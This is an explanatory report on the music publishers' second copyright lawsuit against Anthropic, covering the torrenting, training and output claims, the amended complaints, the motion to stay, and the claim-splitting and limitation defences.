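# The music publishers' $3 billion copyright lawsuit against Anthropic

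## The lawsuit and the copyright law it rests on

*Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* is a US copyright lawsuit in which a group of music publishers accuse the AI company Anthropic of downloading pirated songbooks and training its Claude models on their lyrics without a licence. They filed the suit on 28 January 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California and put the potential damages at more than $3 billion, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG sues Anthropic for $3bn over ‘brazen’ copyright infringement of 20,000+ songs* (2026). The same publishers had sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics of 499 songs. Lawyers in the two cases call the 2023 suit Concord I and the 2026 suit Concord II.

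Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) lists nineteen companies as plaintiffs. They are Concord itself, an independent publisher based in Nashville; sixteen companies that belong to Universal Music Publishing Group, one of the largest music publishers in the world; and two that make up ABKCO, an independent publisher in New York. The defendants are Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in San Francisco in 2021, and two of its founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, a member of the technical staff. The publishers allege that Mann did some of the downloading himself and that Amodei approved it. Both men could be held personally liable, along with the company.

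The judge is Eumi K. Lee, who sits in San Jose and was already in charge of Concord I. The new case first went to a colleague. Anthropic wanted Lee to have both cases, while the publishers took no firm position, according to *Concord Music, Anthropic debate whether court should relate 2d lawsuit* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. On 18 February, Lee found that the two cases were related and took over the second (*Related Case Order*, 2026).

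In December 2026 Concord II is still at an early stage. On 4 November Judge Lee dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Anthropic also contests the claims about its downloads and about the training of Claude, but it had not asked her to dismiss them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit* (2026). The court has not yet decided either claim.

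### What a music publisher owns

A recorded song usually involves two separate properties. One is the composition, which is the music and any lyrics as written. The other is the sound recording, which is one performance of that composition. When the Police recorded "Every Breath You Take" in 1983, they made a recording of a composition by Sting. If another band records the song, there will be two recordings, possibly with different owners, but still only one composition.

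Record companies typically own recordings, while publishers own or control compositions under contracts with songwriters. Publishers license the songs to record companies, film studios, lyrics websites and sheet music makers, collect the money and pass on the songwriters' share. Concord II is about compositions, so the publishers can win it without showing that Anthropic used any recordings.

In US copyright law, a "copy" is any physical object that holds a work in a form stable enough for someone to read, play or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. Paper and hard disks both qualify. The publishers say Anthropic downloaded *The Best Songs Ever*, a songbook that includes the words and tune of "Every Breath You Take". A lyric sheet has only the words, as does a page on a lyrics website, which is stored on a server. Each of the three is a copy of all or a substantial part of the same composition.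 Copying the lyrics without the tune can still infringe, because copyright protects the words too.

The publishers own songs in the songbooks, but not the books themselves, which companies such as Hal Leonard and Alfred Music produce under licence. One downloaded file may therefore contain dozens of the publishers' works. A song that appears in five different files is still one work, so the number of songs in the suit is a poor guide to the number of books.

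### Infringement and fair use

A copyright owner holds several exclusive rights, and two matter most here. The reproduction right covers making copies of the work, and the distribution right covers passing copies to the public, by sale or otherwise. The publishers also invoke the rights to display a work publicly and to prepare "derivative" works, meaning adaptations of it. Anyone who does one of these things without permission or a legal excuse commits direct infringement.

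To prove direct infringement of a song, the publishers must show that they own a valid copyright in it and that the particular defendant copied or distributed it. They don't have to show that the defendant meant to break the law. Someone who copies a song believing it is free to use still infringes, although state of mind can greatly affect the damages. Responsibility for someone else's copying is called secondary liability and has its own tests.

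Fair use is the main excuse. It permits some copying without a licence, and because it is a defence, the burden of establishing it lies with Anthropic. The Copyright Act tells judges to consider four factors:

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** Judges ask whether the use is commercial, and whether it is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a new purpose instead of standing in for the original.
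2. **The nature of the copyrighted work.** Creative works, songs among them, get stronger protection than factual ones.
3. **The amount used.** This covers both how much of the work the copier took and how important that part was. Taking the whole usually counts against the copier, though judges have sometimes excused it when the purpose required it.
4. **The effect on the market.** Here the concern is harm to the potential market for the work or to its value, which can include lost licence fees as well as lost sales.

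A judge weighs these factors together, without a formula, and considers each use separately. The judge could therefore reach different conclusions about keeping a pirated songbook in a company's files and training a model on a page of lyrics, even if the words are identical.

A copyright owner who wins can ask for statutory damages without proving actual loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

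### BitTorrent and the pirate libraries

The publishers' claim about downloading turns on a technical detail of BitTorrent, a protocol by which computers exchange files directly with one another instead of fetching them from a central server. Plenty of people use it lawfully, for instance to hand out free software. A download ("torrenting") goes like this:

1. Somebody who has the complete file runs a program that divides it into many small pieces. That person then publishes a short description of the pieces, the "torrent", with a digital fingerprint for each one.
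2. A downloader opens the torrent in a BitTorrent program. The program looks for other computers that have pieces of the file or want them. These are the peers, and together they form a swarm.
3. The program requests different pieces from different peers at the same time and checks each arriving piece against its fingerprint.
4. Once it has a correct piece, it normally offers that piece to other peers, while the rest of the file is still coming in.
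5. When it has every piece it puts the file together. It usually goes on uploading until the user stops it.

Step 4 is why Concord Music Group and the other publishers allege two infringements in one act. Saving a songbook to disk would be a reproduction, and sending pieces of it to strangers would be a distribution. The step includes the word "normally" because users can set many BitTorrent programs to limit or block uploading, although this slows their downloads because peers tend to favour those who upload. Proof that Anthropic downloaded a book is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that it uploaded pieces of the book. The publishers also say that others probably shared each work "thousands if not tens of thousands of times", an estimate based on how the protocol generally behaves, with no measurement in the complaint to support it.

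The publishers say the books Anthropic downloaded this way came from two pirate libraries, which are collections of books that anonymous operators copy without permission and offer for free. The first, Library Genesis or LibGen, is among the biggest. Its operators are reportedly in Russia, and at least two US federal courts have found it liable for wilful infringement. The second is Pirate Library Mirror, or PiLiMi. Other people had copied LibGen to start a site called Z-Library, which added books of its own. PiLiMi's operators then copied Z-Library and released the result for others to torrent. They wrote, "We deliberately violate the copyright law in most countries."

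According to the complaint, Anthropic took about five million copies of books from LibGen in June 2021. A year later its engineers compared these with the seven million available from PiLiMi, and in July 2022 the company downloaded only the two million or so that it lacked. The collections overlapped so much because the two libraries are related.

The publishers seem to have the order of events wrong when they say that someone mirrored Z-Library as PiLiMi after the FBI shut it down. The FBI seized Z-Library's web addresses in November 2022, four months after the date the publishers give for Anthropic's download from the mirror. This apparent error doesn't affect whether the books were pirated.

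### How a model trains on text, and what it memorises

Claude is a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what should come next. To make one, developers gather an enormous amount of text from websites, books and ready-made datasets. They clean it, for example by removing duplicates, and convert it into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. During training, the model predicts each next token in stretches of this text. Software compares each prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. Further training, using ratings from people and other AI systems, shapes how it answers questions.

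Developers had to copy text to make the model, even though the finished model consists of weights and not a folder of song lyrics. They copy the text when they collect it, again when they clean it and convert it to tokens, and again when they load it into memory for training. Concord Music Group and its co-plaintiffs treat these copies as acts of infringement in their own right, and they allege that Anthropic repeats the process for each new version of Claude.

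In April 2026, Anthropic said in Concord I that it had trained Claude on the lyrics at issue in that case, along with a huge quantity of other copyrighted material, according to *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), a summary by PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright filings. In September, it added that a general-purpose model needs essentially all publicly available web text and that it had collected lyrics only as a by-product, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). Concord I covers 499 songs and older models. Anthropic's statements there make it likely that the many more songs in Concord II were also used to train the newer models, but the publishers still have to prove it.

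Engineers say that a model has memorised a passage when it can output the passage word for word, or nearly so, without being given the text. Repetition is a large part of the cause. If the same lyric appears on a hundred web pages, each appearance pushes the model's weights in the same direction, until the opening line is enough to make every following word close to certain. A famous chorus is therefore a very strong candidate for memorisation, while an obscure poem that appears once probably isn't. The publishers quote an internal Anthropic report on language models (LMs): "Large LMs memorize A LOT, like a LOT." This is strong evidence about models in general, but it doesn't establish that Claude can recite any particular song.

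A model that has memorised a lyric will not necessarily show it to users. Developers can add filters, called guardrails, to stop a model from printing lyrics that it could otherwise produce. These filters do not change the model's weights or remove the copies that developers made during training. Developers may therefore have copied a song to train a model that never prints a line of it, so the lawyers argue about training and output separately.

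### The stages of a lawsuit

A civil case in a US federal court can go through five main stages, though the parties may settle at any point.

- **Complaint:** the plaintiff sets out the facts it alleges and the legal claims it draws from them.
- **Motion to dismiss:** the defendant argues that a claim fails even if the alleged facts are true, and a judge who agrees may grant "leave to amend", which is permission to plead the claim again.
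- **Discovery:** each side has to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath.
- **Summary judgment:** a party asks the judge to decide a claim without a trial, on the ground that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter.
- **Trial:** a jury, which the publishers have demanded here, hears the witnesses and settles the facts that remain in dispute.

Concord I gives an idea of the pace, since it took three years to reach an argument on fair use, the central defence. The publishers filed the case in October 2023. In early 2025 Judge Lee dismissed their secondary liability claims with leave to amend, as Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports. She had set April 2025 as the end of fact discovery, but several extensions moved the deadline to 12 November, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *No Bartz II Judge Lee rejects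 Concord Music's request to amend complaint* (2025). Both sides moved for summary judgment in the spring of 2026. She heard their fair use arguments on 30 October and called Anthropic's "slippery", as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported. Her ruling will probably have a strong influence on Concord II, where the training claim raises much the same question before the same judge.

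## What the complaint claims, and for which songs

The January 2026 complaint in Concord II contains five claims, or counts, and training is only one part of it. Concord Music Group and the other publishers make different accusations across the counts, against different people and over different songs.

| Count | Defendants | Songs | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Direct infringement by torrenting | Anthropic, Amodei and Mann | 714 (Exhibit A) | Downloading songbooks from LibGen and PiLiMi with BitTorrent, and uploading them to others in the process |
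| II. Direct infringement in training and output | Anthropic | 20,517 (Exhibit B) | Copying lyrics to train newer Claude models, and reproducing or adapting those lyrics in Claude's answers |
| III. Contributory infringement | Anthropic | Exhibit B | Knowingly helping and encouraging Claude's users to copy lyrics |
| IV. Vicarious infringement | Anthropic | Exhibit B | Profiting from users' copying while having the power to stop it |
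| V. Removal of copyright management information | Anthropic | Exhibit B | Stripping titles, writers' names and copyright notices from lyrics |

The publishers later changed the contributory count completely and dropped the vicarious one.

### What each count says

In the torrenting count, the publishers argue that every download was an infringement in itself, whatever Anthropic did with the file afterwards. On that theory, they don't need to show that Anthropic trained a model on any songbook. They also call it "likely" that the defendants torrented films and recorded music, which would also contain the publishers' compositions. The only reason they give is the defendants' long use of BitTorrent, so for now this is speculation.

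The training and output count covers two kinds of copying that need different proof. Training copies are internal to Anthropic, and the evidence for them is in the company's datasets. Output copies arise when Claude gives a user existing lyrics, and the publishers need the text of actual answers to prove them. The publishers allege that Anthropic's guardrails protect only a limited set of songs, including those in Concord I, and that a request for a "new" song in an artist's style can still produce existing lyrics.

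The publishers offer little evidence about Claude's output. They say Tom Brown, another Anthropic founder, asked Claude for the lyrics to Bob Dylan's "Desolation Row" in early 2023, shortly before its public release, and that a colleague asked for "We Found Love". These prompts suggest that Anthropic knew people would want lyrics, but they are more than two years older than the models in this case. The publishers don't quote any lyrics produced by a newer model. Instead, they cite the scientific literature and say they will get examples through discovery. Anthropic focused on output when it asked Judge Lee to dismiss part of the case, Music Business Worldwide reported.

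The contributory and vicarious counts are both based on copying by Claude's users and by businesses that build Claude into their own software. For contributory infringement, the publishers rely on what Anthropic knew. The company studies how people use Claude, and one category of request it identified was help to "find, analyze, or modify song lyrics". The publishers also cite the guardrails as evidence, arguing that Anthropic would not have built and improved them without having seen Claude reproduce lyrics. That is a reasonable inference about lyrics in general, though a company might also add a filter as a precaution or in response to a lawsuit.

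The publishers claim vicarious infringement on the grounds that Anthropic can control the infringement and makes money from it. They say Anthropic could filter answers or cut users off. They also say many business customers pay by the amount of text they send and receive, so Anthropic earns money from both a request for lyrics and the answer.

The last count concerns copyright management information, which for a song includes its title, writers and owner. The publishers require licensed lyrics websites to display these details. They allege that Anthropic removed the details with extraction tools, programs that keep the main text of a web page and discard the rest, such as menus and footers. In June 2021, according to the complaint, Mann and a third founder, Jared Kaplan, compared several tools and decided that one left in too much "useless junk".

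The publishers say the junk included copyright notices. They describe a chat in which a colleague showed the two men a page where the tool had left a notice in place. The chat also included praise for a rival program that removed it. But a tool that discards footers will discard notices even if nobody is thinking about copyright, and the publishers must also show that Anthropic knew, or had good reason to know, that the removal would help or hide infringement. They also allege that Anthropic removed this information while torrenting. That fits badly with their statement elsewhere in the complaint that the torrented songbooks print the information alongside the songs.

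### The 714 songs and the 20,517 songs

Short press summaries tended to conflate the two lists. *Anthropic Hit With 2nd Music IP Suit, This Time For $3B* (Konnath, 2026) described a $3 billion suit over sheet music and songbooks. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline carried a report of $3 billion in potential damages for more than 20,000 songs. A reader of both could easily conclude that the publishers accuse Anthropic of pirating songbooks containing 20,000 of their songs.

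The complaint has separate song lists for the torrenting count and the counts about Claude. The torrenting list has 714 songs, including "Wild Horses", "Sweet Caroline" and "Viva La Vida". At the legal maximum of $150,000 per song, those would come to about $107 million, so nearly all of the $3 billion depends on the 20,517 songs in the counts about Claude. PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026) correctly keeps the two lists separate. Adding them together could count some songs twice, since a song could be on both.

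The evidence behind Exhibit A includes the catalogues that Anthropic downloaded with each pirate collection, which give details such as title, author and ISBN. The publishers say these catalogues list many hundreds of books containing their songs. One is a Rolling Stones guitar book for *Let It Bleed*, which includes "Gimme Shelter". A catalogue entry is good evidence that a book was in the collection, but to win on a particular song, the publishers will still have to show that Anthropic received the file and that the song was in it.

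For the 20,517 songs in Exhibit B, the publishers rely on a broader inference. They name large datasets that they say contain their lyrics, but they do not trace each song to a particular file. This is normal at the start of a case, because only Anthropic has the full training data, so much of the proof for these songs has to come from discovery.

The publishers call both lists "illustrative and non-exhaustive". They say they own or control millions of compositions and that the torrented books contained "hundreds or thousands" of them, so they may try to add songs later. They allege that they own or control every listed song, "in whole or in part", and that each has a US copyright registration. Anthropic can challenge both claims song by song, so a longer list would give the publishers more to prove.

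### Where the training lyrics allegedly came from

Anthropic has published only a general description of its recent training data. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it listed public information from the internet, non-public data from other companies, material from paid contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and data it had generated itself. The publishers allege four more specific sources:

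- **Websites that Anthropic scraped itself.** Scraping means collecting pages automatically with software.
- **Common Crawl.** This is a huge public archive of web pages. The publishers say it includes lyrics from MusixMatch, LyricFind and Genius, all of which had permission to display them.
- **The Pile.** Researchers released this collection of texts at the end of 2020. It contains Books3, a set of pirated books, and captions from 173,651 YouTube videos, which the publishers say include official music videos.
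- **Printed books.** Anthropic bought physical books in bulk and scanned them. The publishers say hundreds or more of these were songbooks and sheet music collections.

The January complaint bases its claims about The Pile and Common Crawl on a research paper that Anthropic published in December 2021, almost four years before Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The publishers assert that Anthropic still uses The Pile for its latest models, but they cite no document to support this. In April, they amended the complaint to add that Anthropic had admitted training on The Pile, Books3 and Common Crawl. They did not tie those admissions to any particular version of Claude, so they still need to show that the newer models were trained on these datasets.

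The books from LibGen and PiLiMi are not among the four sources. The publishers say Anthropic denies having trained any commercial Claude model on them. The training claim does involve a different pirated collection, Books3. The publishers quote an internal Anthropic memo that described it as "183k pirated books", with a plus sign beside "high quality" and a minus sign beside "legal status". The memo is evidence that people at Anthropic knew Books3 was pirated, but it doesn't show which of the 20,517 songs were in it.

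### Which versions of Claude are covered

The publishers divided their two lawsuits by the models' release dates. Concord I covers the older models, and Concord II covers those Anthropic released after the publishers filed their amended complaint in Concord I. The Concord II complaint, filed in January, names, "among others", Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Haiku and Opus, which came out between September and November 2025. It also covers any models Anthropic was still training at the time.

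This division works only if training a new model is a new infringement. The publishers say it is, because Anthropic trains each model "anew and from scratch" on a freshly copied body of text. They concede in passing that the company may begin with data it has already collected. If so, it might not download a lyrics page again, but it would presumably still make the later copies that training requires. The publishers' theory therefore probably still holds, though nobody outside Anthropic yet knows how many new copies it made for each model.

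Treating each model separately lets the publishers sue over conduct that Concord I doesn't cover. It also lets them describe the infringement as continuing, which helps their request for a court order to stop it. The statutory damages don't increase with the number of models, because a court awards them once per song.

### What the publishers want besides money

The publishers ask for a permanent injunction, a court order that would forbid Anthropic, Amodei and Mann to infringe any of the publishers' copyrights, including those in songs on neither list. To get such an order, a plaintiff generally has to show harm that money cannot repair, which is probably why the publishers say the damage to songwriters is "effectively impossible to measure". In Concord I, Judge Lee refused them a preliminary injunction, which would have applied while the case was running. She found in March 2025 that money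 could compensate for any harm, as Music Business Worldwide reported. Her decision isn't encouraging for the publishers, but it doesn't settle whether they could get a permanent injunction if they win.

The publishers also want Anthropic to account for its training data by identifying the lyrics and "other copyrighted works" on which it trained Claude, explaining how it collected and processed them, and naming any outside companies that helped. Because the request extends well beyond music, authors and news publishers might learn a good deal about the use of their own work if Judge Lee granted it in full.

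Finally, the publishers ask the judge to order the destruction of all infringing copies under court supervision, followed by a sworn report from the defendants. It is unclear how such an order would apply to Claude. The publishers don't mention the models in this request, but elsewhere in the complaint they allege that training "encoded" their lyrics in the models. If a court accepted this, it might treat a model as an infringing copy, and the publishers could then ask for its destruction too. The Copyright Act allows judges to order destruction but does not require it.

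### How the complaint changed during 2026

The publishers filed a new version on 6 April, along with a redline, a copy that marks each change from the original. Concord Music Group's *First Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) still has five counts, and its text still gives the number of songs as 714 and 20,517. The main change is in the contributory count, which kept its name and little else:

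| | January complaint | April complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Anthropic | Amodei and Mann |
| Who did the copying | Claude's users and business customers | Mann and other Anthropic employees |
| Conduct | Copying lyrics through Claude | Torrenting songbooks |
| Songs | Exhibit B | Exhibit A |

The publishers now say Amodei directed Mann and other employees to torrent the books, and that Mann directed the employees who downloaded from PiLiMi. This gives them a second way to hold each man liable. It matters most for Amodei, because they do not allege that he ran BitTorrent himself, and a court might not treat approving a download as making one. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026) attributes the change to a new Supreme Court ruling that contributory infringement requires intent. The publishers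 dropped the allegation that Anthropic contributed to its users' copying but kept the vicarious count about the same users.

The April version also added Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, both from February 2026, to the list of models, and included documents that had recently become public in Bartz, the book authors' case. Several concern the downloads, and others concern Claude itself, including emails between Anthropic employees and outside researchers about how Claude "reconstructs (copyrighted) training data with little prompting effort". This is better evidence of memorisation than the January complaint had, but the publishers still quoted no song lyric from a newer model. They also argued that Claude harms the market for songs, quoting a memo in which Amodei predicted that AI training would concentrate wealth in more and more industries, including music.

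Later in the year the publishers dropped the vicarious count with Judge Lee's approval. They dropped it "without prejudice", which means they may bring it back. They then filed a second amended complaint that was identical to the April one except for that change, according to AI Musicpreneur, a website that drew on reporting by Digital Music News. If that is right, the song lists stayed the same again, and four claims remained: torrenting, training and output, the founders' contributory infringement, and the removal of copyright management information. This is the version that Anthropic asked Judge Lee to dismiss in part.

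This complaint is easy to confuse with one from the older case, Concord I, which has a second amended complaint of its own. In that case, the publishers permanently dropped their contributory and vicarious claims on 20 April, in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026). The complaint they filed afterwards leaves those claims out, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic I Second Amended Complaint* (2026) reported.

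### Anthropic's public response

Anthropic has argued its side mainly in court, but it commented publicly on a later lawsuit that Sony and Warner brought through the law firm representing the publishers in Concord I and II. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the two companies were "recycling allegations from cases already before the courts", and Anthropic said it would defend itself "robustly".

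Concord II was one of those earlier cases, so the remark does not rebut its claims. It would be only half fair as a criticism of Concord II, because the training claim repeats the theory of Concord I, with newer models and about forty times as many songs, but the torrenting claim is new. The publishers had tried to add the torrenting claim to Concord I, and Anthropic successfully objected that it would "fundamentally transform" that case.

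## Why the publishers sued a second time, and whether in time

The publishers filed Concord II because Judge Lee refused in October 2025 to let them add torrenting claims to Concord I. The refusal also suggests two defences Anthropic might use: that the publishers have split a single dispute between two lawsuits, and that they sued too late.

### Concord I up to the summer of 2025

The publishers filed Concord I in October 2023 in Nashville, where Concord is based. Anthropic objected that a Tennessee court had no jurisdiction over a San Francisco company. The judge agreed and transferred the case to the Northern District of California in June 2024. That August, Anthropic (2024) asked the California court to dismiss every claim except direct infringement.

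Judge Lee dismissed those claims in March 2025, and the publishers refiled them in April. On 6 October she let the new versions go ahead, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Piracy claims can't be added to music publishers' copyright case against Anthropic*. By then the case covered training, Claude's output, copying by users and the removal of copyright management information, but not BitTorrent.

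The torrenting became public in Bartz, the book authors' case. In July 2025, Judge William Alsup's *Order on Class Certification* described how an Anthropic co-founder had used BitTorrent to copy LibGen in June 2021. The music publishers say they learned of the copying only from that order, as Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025) reported.

### The refused amendment

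On 11 August 2025 the publishers asked to amend their Concord I complaint, citing evidence that had emerged "in recent weeks". Concord's *Notice of Motion and Motion* (2025) proposed adding the downloads to the existing copying claim, bringing a new claim for the uploads, and expanding the list of songs to include those in the torrented books.

The publishers asked to amend their complaint eight months after the deadline. A party that misses the deadline must show "good cause", which federal judges in California assess mainly by how diligent the party has been. So the two sides argued less about the torrenting than about when the publishers should have found out about it.

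The publishers said Anthropic had hidden the conduct they now wanted to add to the case. In its *Defendant's Opp. to Mot. for Leave to Amend* (2025), Anthropic replied that the publishers had long known of the allegations and had "expressly disclaimed reliance on" them. It accused the publishers of trying to transform the case "at the eleventh hour". When they also asked for more time for discovery, Anthropic (2025) objected that a case about 499 songs would become one about "potentially millions of books".

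While that motion was pending, the publishers also demanded documents about the torrenting. On 8 September Susan van Keulen, the magistrate judge who handles discovery disputes in the case, gave Anthropic three days to hand over the text and metadata of its LibGen and PiLiMi collections, along with unredacted briefs from Bartz, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). She put off deciding the publishers' request for all documents about Anthropic's use of BitTorrent until Judge Lee had ruled on the amendment.

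Judge Lee refused the amendment at a hearing on 8 October. "I don't see any diligence in terms of exploring this theory," she said, as reported by Miller (2025) in *Anthropic won't face US claims over shadow libraries from music publishers*. She gave no reasons in her written order, so the only ones available are those she gave at the hearing. She did not find that the torrenting was lawful or that the publishers had no claim.

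Another judge might have allowed the amendment. In 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same district, allowed authors suing Meta to add a claim about BitTorrent uploads almost three years into their case. He called the decision "quite difficult" in his *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint*.

### The publishers' choices

The publishers could have carried on with Concord I and appealed against the refusal, but a party normally can't appeal against such a ruling until the whole case is over, which could have taken years. They could also have given up on the torrenting claims, but Anthropic had just agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims about the same downloads.

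In early September the publishers had already told Judge Lee that they would file a separate lawsuit if she refused to let them amend their complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Firms Threaten Anthropic With New Suit Including Piracy Claim* (2025). Unlike an amendment, a new suit would let them name Amodei and Mann as defendants, cover newer versions of Claude and list far more songs without disturbing a case that was nearly ready for summary judgment. The disadvantages were the cost of litigating two cases at once and the two defences that Anthropic might raise.

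### Anthropic's motion to pause Concord II

On 10 March 2026, Anthropic asked the court to pause the second case. Its *Motion to Stay* (2026) argued that Concord II "reprises" the theories of Concord I on a much longer list of songs, and that a fair use ruling in the first case might resolve most of the second. Without a pause, Anthropic argued, the two sides would have to investigate the ownership and registration of more than 20,000 songs, perhaps unnecessarily. Anthropic conceded that the torrenting claim was new, but said it concerned only 714 songs, or about 3% of the total.

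In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Stay* (2026), the publishers accused Anthropic of changing its position. They quoted its 2025 statement that torrenting would require discovery on issues "foreign to" Concord I. If the subjects were so different, they argued, a ruling on training could not resolve the torrenting claim, so there was no reason to wait for one. They added that Anthropic's witnesses had already shown "faded recollections" of events four or five years old.

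A week later, Anthropic denied in its *Reply Brief in Support of Motion to Stay* (2026) that it had changed its position. It said the publishers could pursue torrenting, but separately and after Concord I, because they had been too slow to raise it there. They could have filed a suit about torrenting alone, it argued, but instead combined it with familiar claims over 20,517 songs.

The two positions are compatible, because in 2025 Anthropic was describing the torrenting claim and in 2026 it was mostly describing the rest of the new complaint. Both times, though, it chose the description that would keep torrenting out of court for longer. Its claim that the delay would last "mere months" was also optimistic, since the motion had asked for a pause until the final resolution of Concord I or, failing that, until the end of any appeal from summary judgment.

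The publishers also changed their position. In September 2025, when they wanted to pursue the old and new claims in one lawsuit, they called them "closely related". By March 2026, they were calling the torrenting claims "entirely unrelated" to the issues in Concord I.

Judge Lee denied the indefinite stay on 24 April. In her *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026), she found that it would "more likely delay than expedite global resolution of the related actions". She wrote that Concord II, which she called the "BitTorrent Case", contained claims and theories that Concord I did not, and that discovery on those should go ahead whatever happened in the first case.

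Judge Lee did give Anthropic a shorter pause of about 90 days in both cases and in a related one brought by the publisher BMG, partly because the publishers had just moved to drop their secondary liability claims in Concord I. She also took the burden of 20,517 songs seriously, and told the parties to consider trying a representative group of songs first, which lawyers call a bellwether plan.

### The rule against splitting a claim

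A plaintiff generally must bring all its claims against a defendant over the same events in one lawsuit. Otherwise it could sue repeatedly over one dispute until a judge or jury agreed with it. If the first case has ended in a final judgment, the rule is called claim preclusion, or res judicata. If both cases are still open, the defendant can object to "claim splitting", and the judge may dismiss the second suit, pause it or combine it with the first.

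The most unfavorable precedent for the publishers is *Adams v. California Department of Health Services*, a 2007 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Lee. A plaintiff had tried to add claims after the deadline, failed to show good cause, and put them in a new lawsuit. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of that lawsuit with prejudice, meaning the claims could not be filed again. It reasoned that plaintiffs should not be able to get around a refused amendment by filing a new suit.

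That is close to what happened here, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World raised the possibility of preclusion right after Judge Lee's refusal in 2025. But the rule applies only if the two suits involve the same claim and the same parties, or parties closely connected to them. Judges decide whether the claims are the same mainly by looking at whether they arise from the same core of facts. They also consider whether the claims involve the same legal right and much the same evidence.

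On that test, the publishers have the stronger argument about torrenting. Downloading songbooks from a pirate library in 2021 is a different act from training a model on lyrics, and it calls for different witnesses. Any uploads would have infringed a different right. Nearly all the songs are different too. Anthropic counted at least seven of the 714 among the 499 in Concord I, and the claims over those songs are the most vulnerable. Anthropic would also have trouble explaining why issues that were "foreign" to Concord I in 2025 now belong to the same claim. Its best reply would be that the publishers themselves used the words "closely related."

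The training claim is less vulnerable to this rule than it looks, because it concerns later models, and a plaintiff's first suit doesn't have to cover events that haven't happened yet.

Judge Lee has not ruled on claim splitting. Her remark in April that Concord II raises distinct claims helps the publishers, although she made it while deciding whether to grant a pause. The defence may become more important once Concord I ends, because Anthropic reserved the right, in a footnote to its motion, to argue preclusion if that case reaches a final judgment.

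### The three-year limit

The Copyright Act gives an owner three years to sue after a claim has "accrued" but does not define the term. Under the injury rule, a claim accrues when the infringement happens. Under the discovery rule, it accrues when the owner discovers the infringement or reasonably should have discovered it. Each infringement has its own three-year period.

| Starting point | Date | Three years later | Suit of 28 January 2026 |
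|---|---|---|---|
| LibGen download | June 2021 | June 2024 | About 19 months late |
| PiLiMi download | July 2022 | July 2025 | About six months late |
| Alleged discovery | July 2025 | July 2028 | In time |

Under the injury rule, the publishers are therefore too late for both downloads. They would still be in time for any copying or uploading on or after 28 January 2023, three years before they sued, but the claim is mainly about the downloads. The training claim is in time because the models at issue came out from September 2025 onwards.

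When the court refused the amendment, the publishers lost a possible way around the injury rule. A claim added to an existing lawsuit sometimes counts as filed on the day the suit began, provided it arises from the same conduct. The publishers filed Concord I in October 2023, when the periods for suing over both downloads were still running. But they would have had to persuade Judge Lee that torrenting was part of the conduct they had originally sued over, which is hard for songs that weren't in that complaint.

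The Ninth Circuit applies the discovery rule, which helps the publishers. They also benefit from the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy*. Sherman Nealy, who had co-founded a record label in Miami, sued in 2018 over uses of its music going back to 2008. He said his former partner had licensed the music without authority while Nealy was in prison. Some courts allowed an owner with a timely claim to recover damages only for the three years before the suit. The Supreme Court rejected that limit 6–3, so an owner who sues in time can recover for older infringements too.

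The torrenting claim depends on both the discovery rule and *Nealy*. Both downloads took place more than three years before the suit, so the publishers sued too late over them unless the discovery rule applies. Even then, without *Nealy*, a court could still award the publishers nothing for either download.

The publishers could still lose the protection of the discovery rule. In *Nealy* the majority only assumed that the rule was valid, because Warner Chappell had not challenged it in the lower court. The three dissenters thought the Copyright Act probably has no general discovery rule. If the Supreme Court agreed with them while Concord II was still open, most of the torrenting claim could be barred as too late.

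### Whether the 2025 finding on diligence matters

Under the discovery rule, a judge considers when a reasonably diligent owner would have found out about the infringement. Judge Lee has said that she saw no diligence from these publishers, but she was deciding whether they had investigated quickly enough during Concord I, and the limitation question concerns an earlier period.

The claim is late if a reasonably diligent publisher would have known about the downloads before 28 January 2023. Otherwise it is in time, even if the publishers were careless after that date. Anthropic had not yet released Claude to the public by then, and the publishers did not file Concord I until almost nine months later.

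In its motion to pause the case, Anthropic said the publishers had sought no discovery on how it acquired data until 19 months into the discovery period, so the delay it criticized fell in 2024 and 2025. If Judge Lee decided that they should have uncovered the torrenting in early 2024, they would have had until early 2027 to sue. The 2025 finding therefore does them little harm unless Anthropic can also show that they should have followed up on clues from before 2023.

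The publishers respond that Anthropic concealed the torrenting during Concord I and is still concealing its full extent. They may not need this argument under the discovery rule, because Concord I began after the critical date, but it could matter much more under the injury rule. Courts can pause a limitation period when a defendant has hidden the wrongdoing, and both periods still had time left when Concord I began. The publishers would probably have to show that Anthropic actively misled them, since silence is usually not enough. Anthropic maintains that they could have learned about the torrenting through ordinary discovery.

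### Anthropic's defence against other late claims

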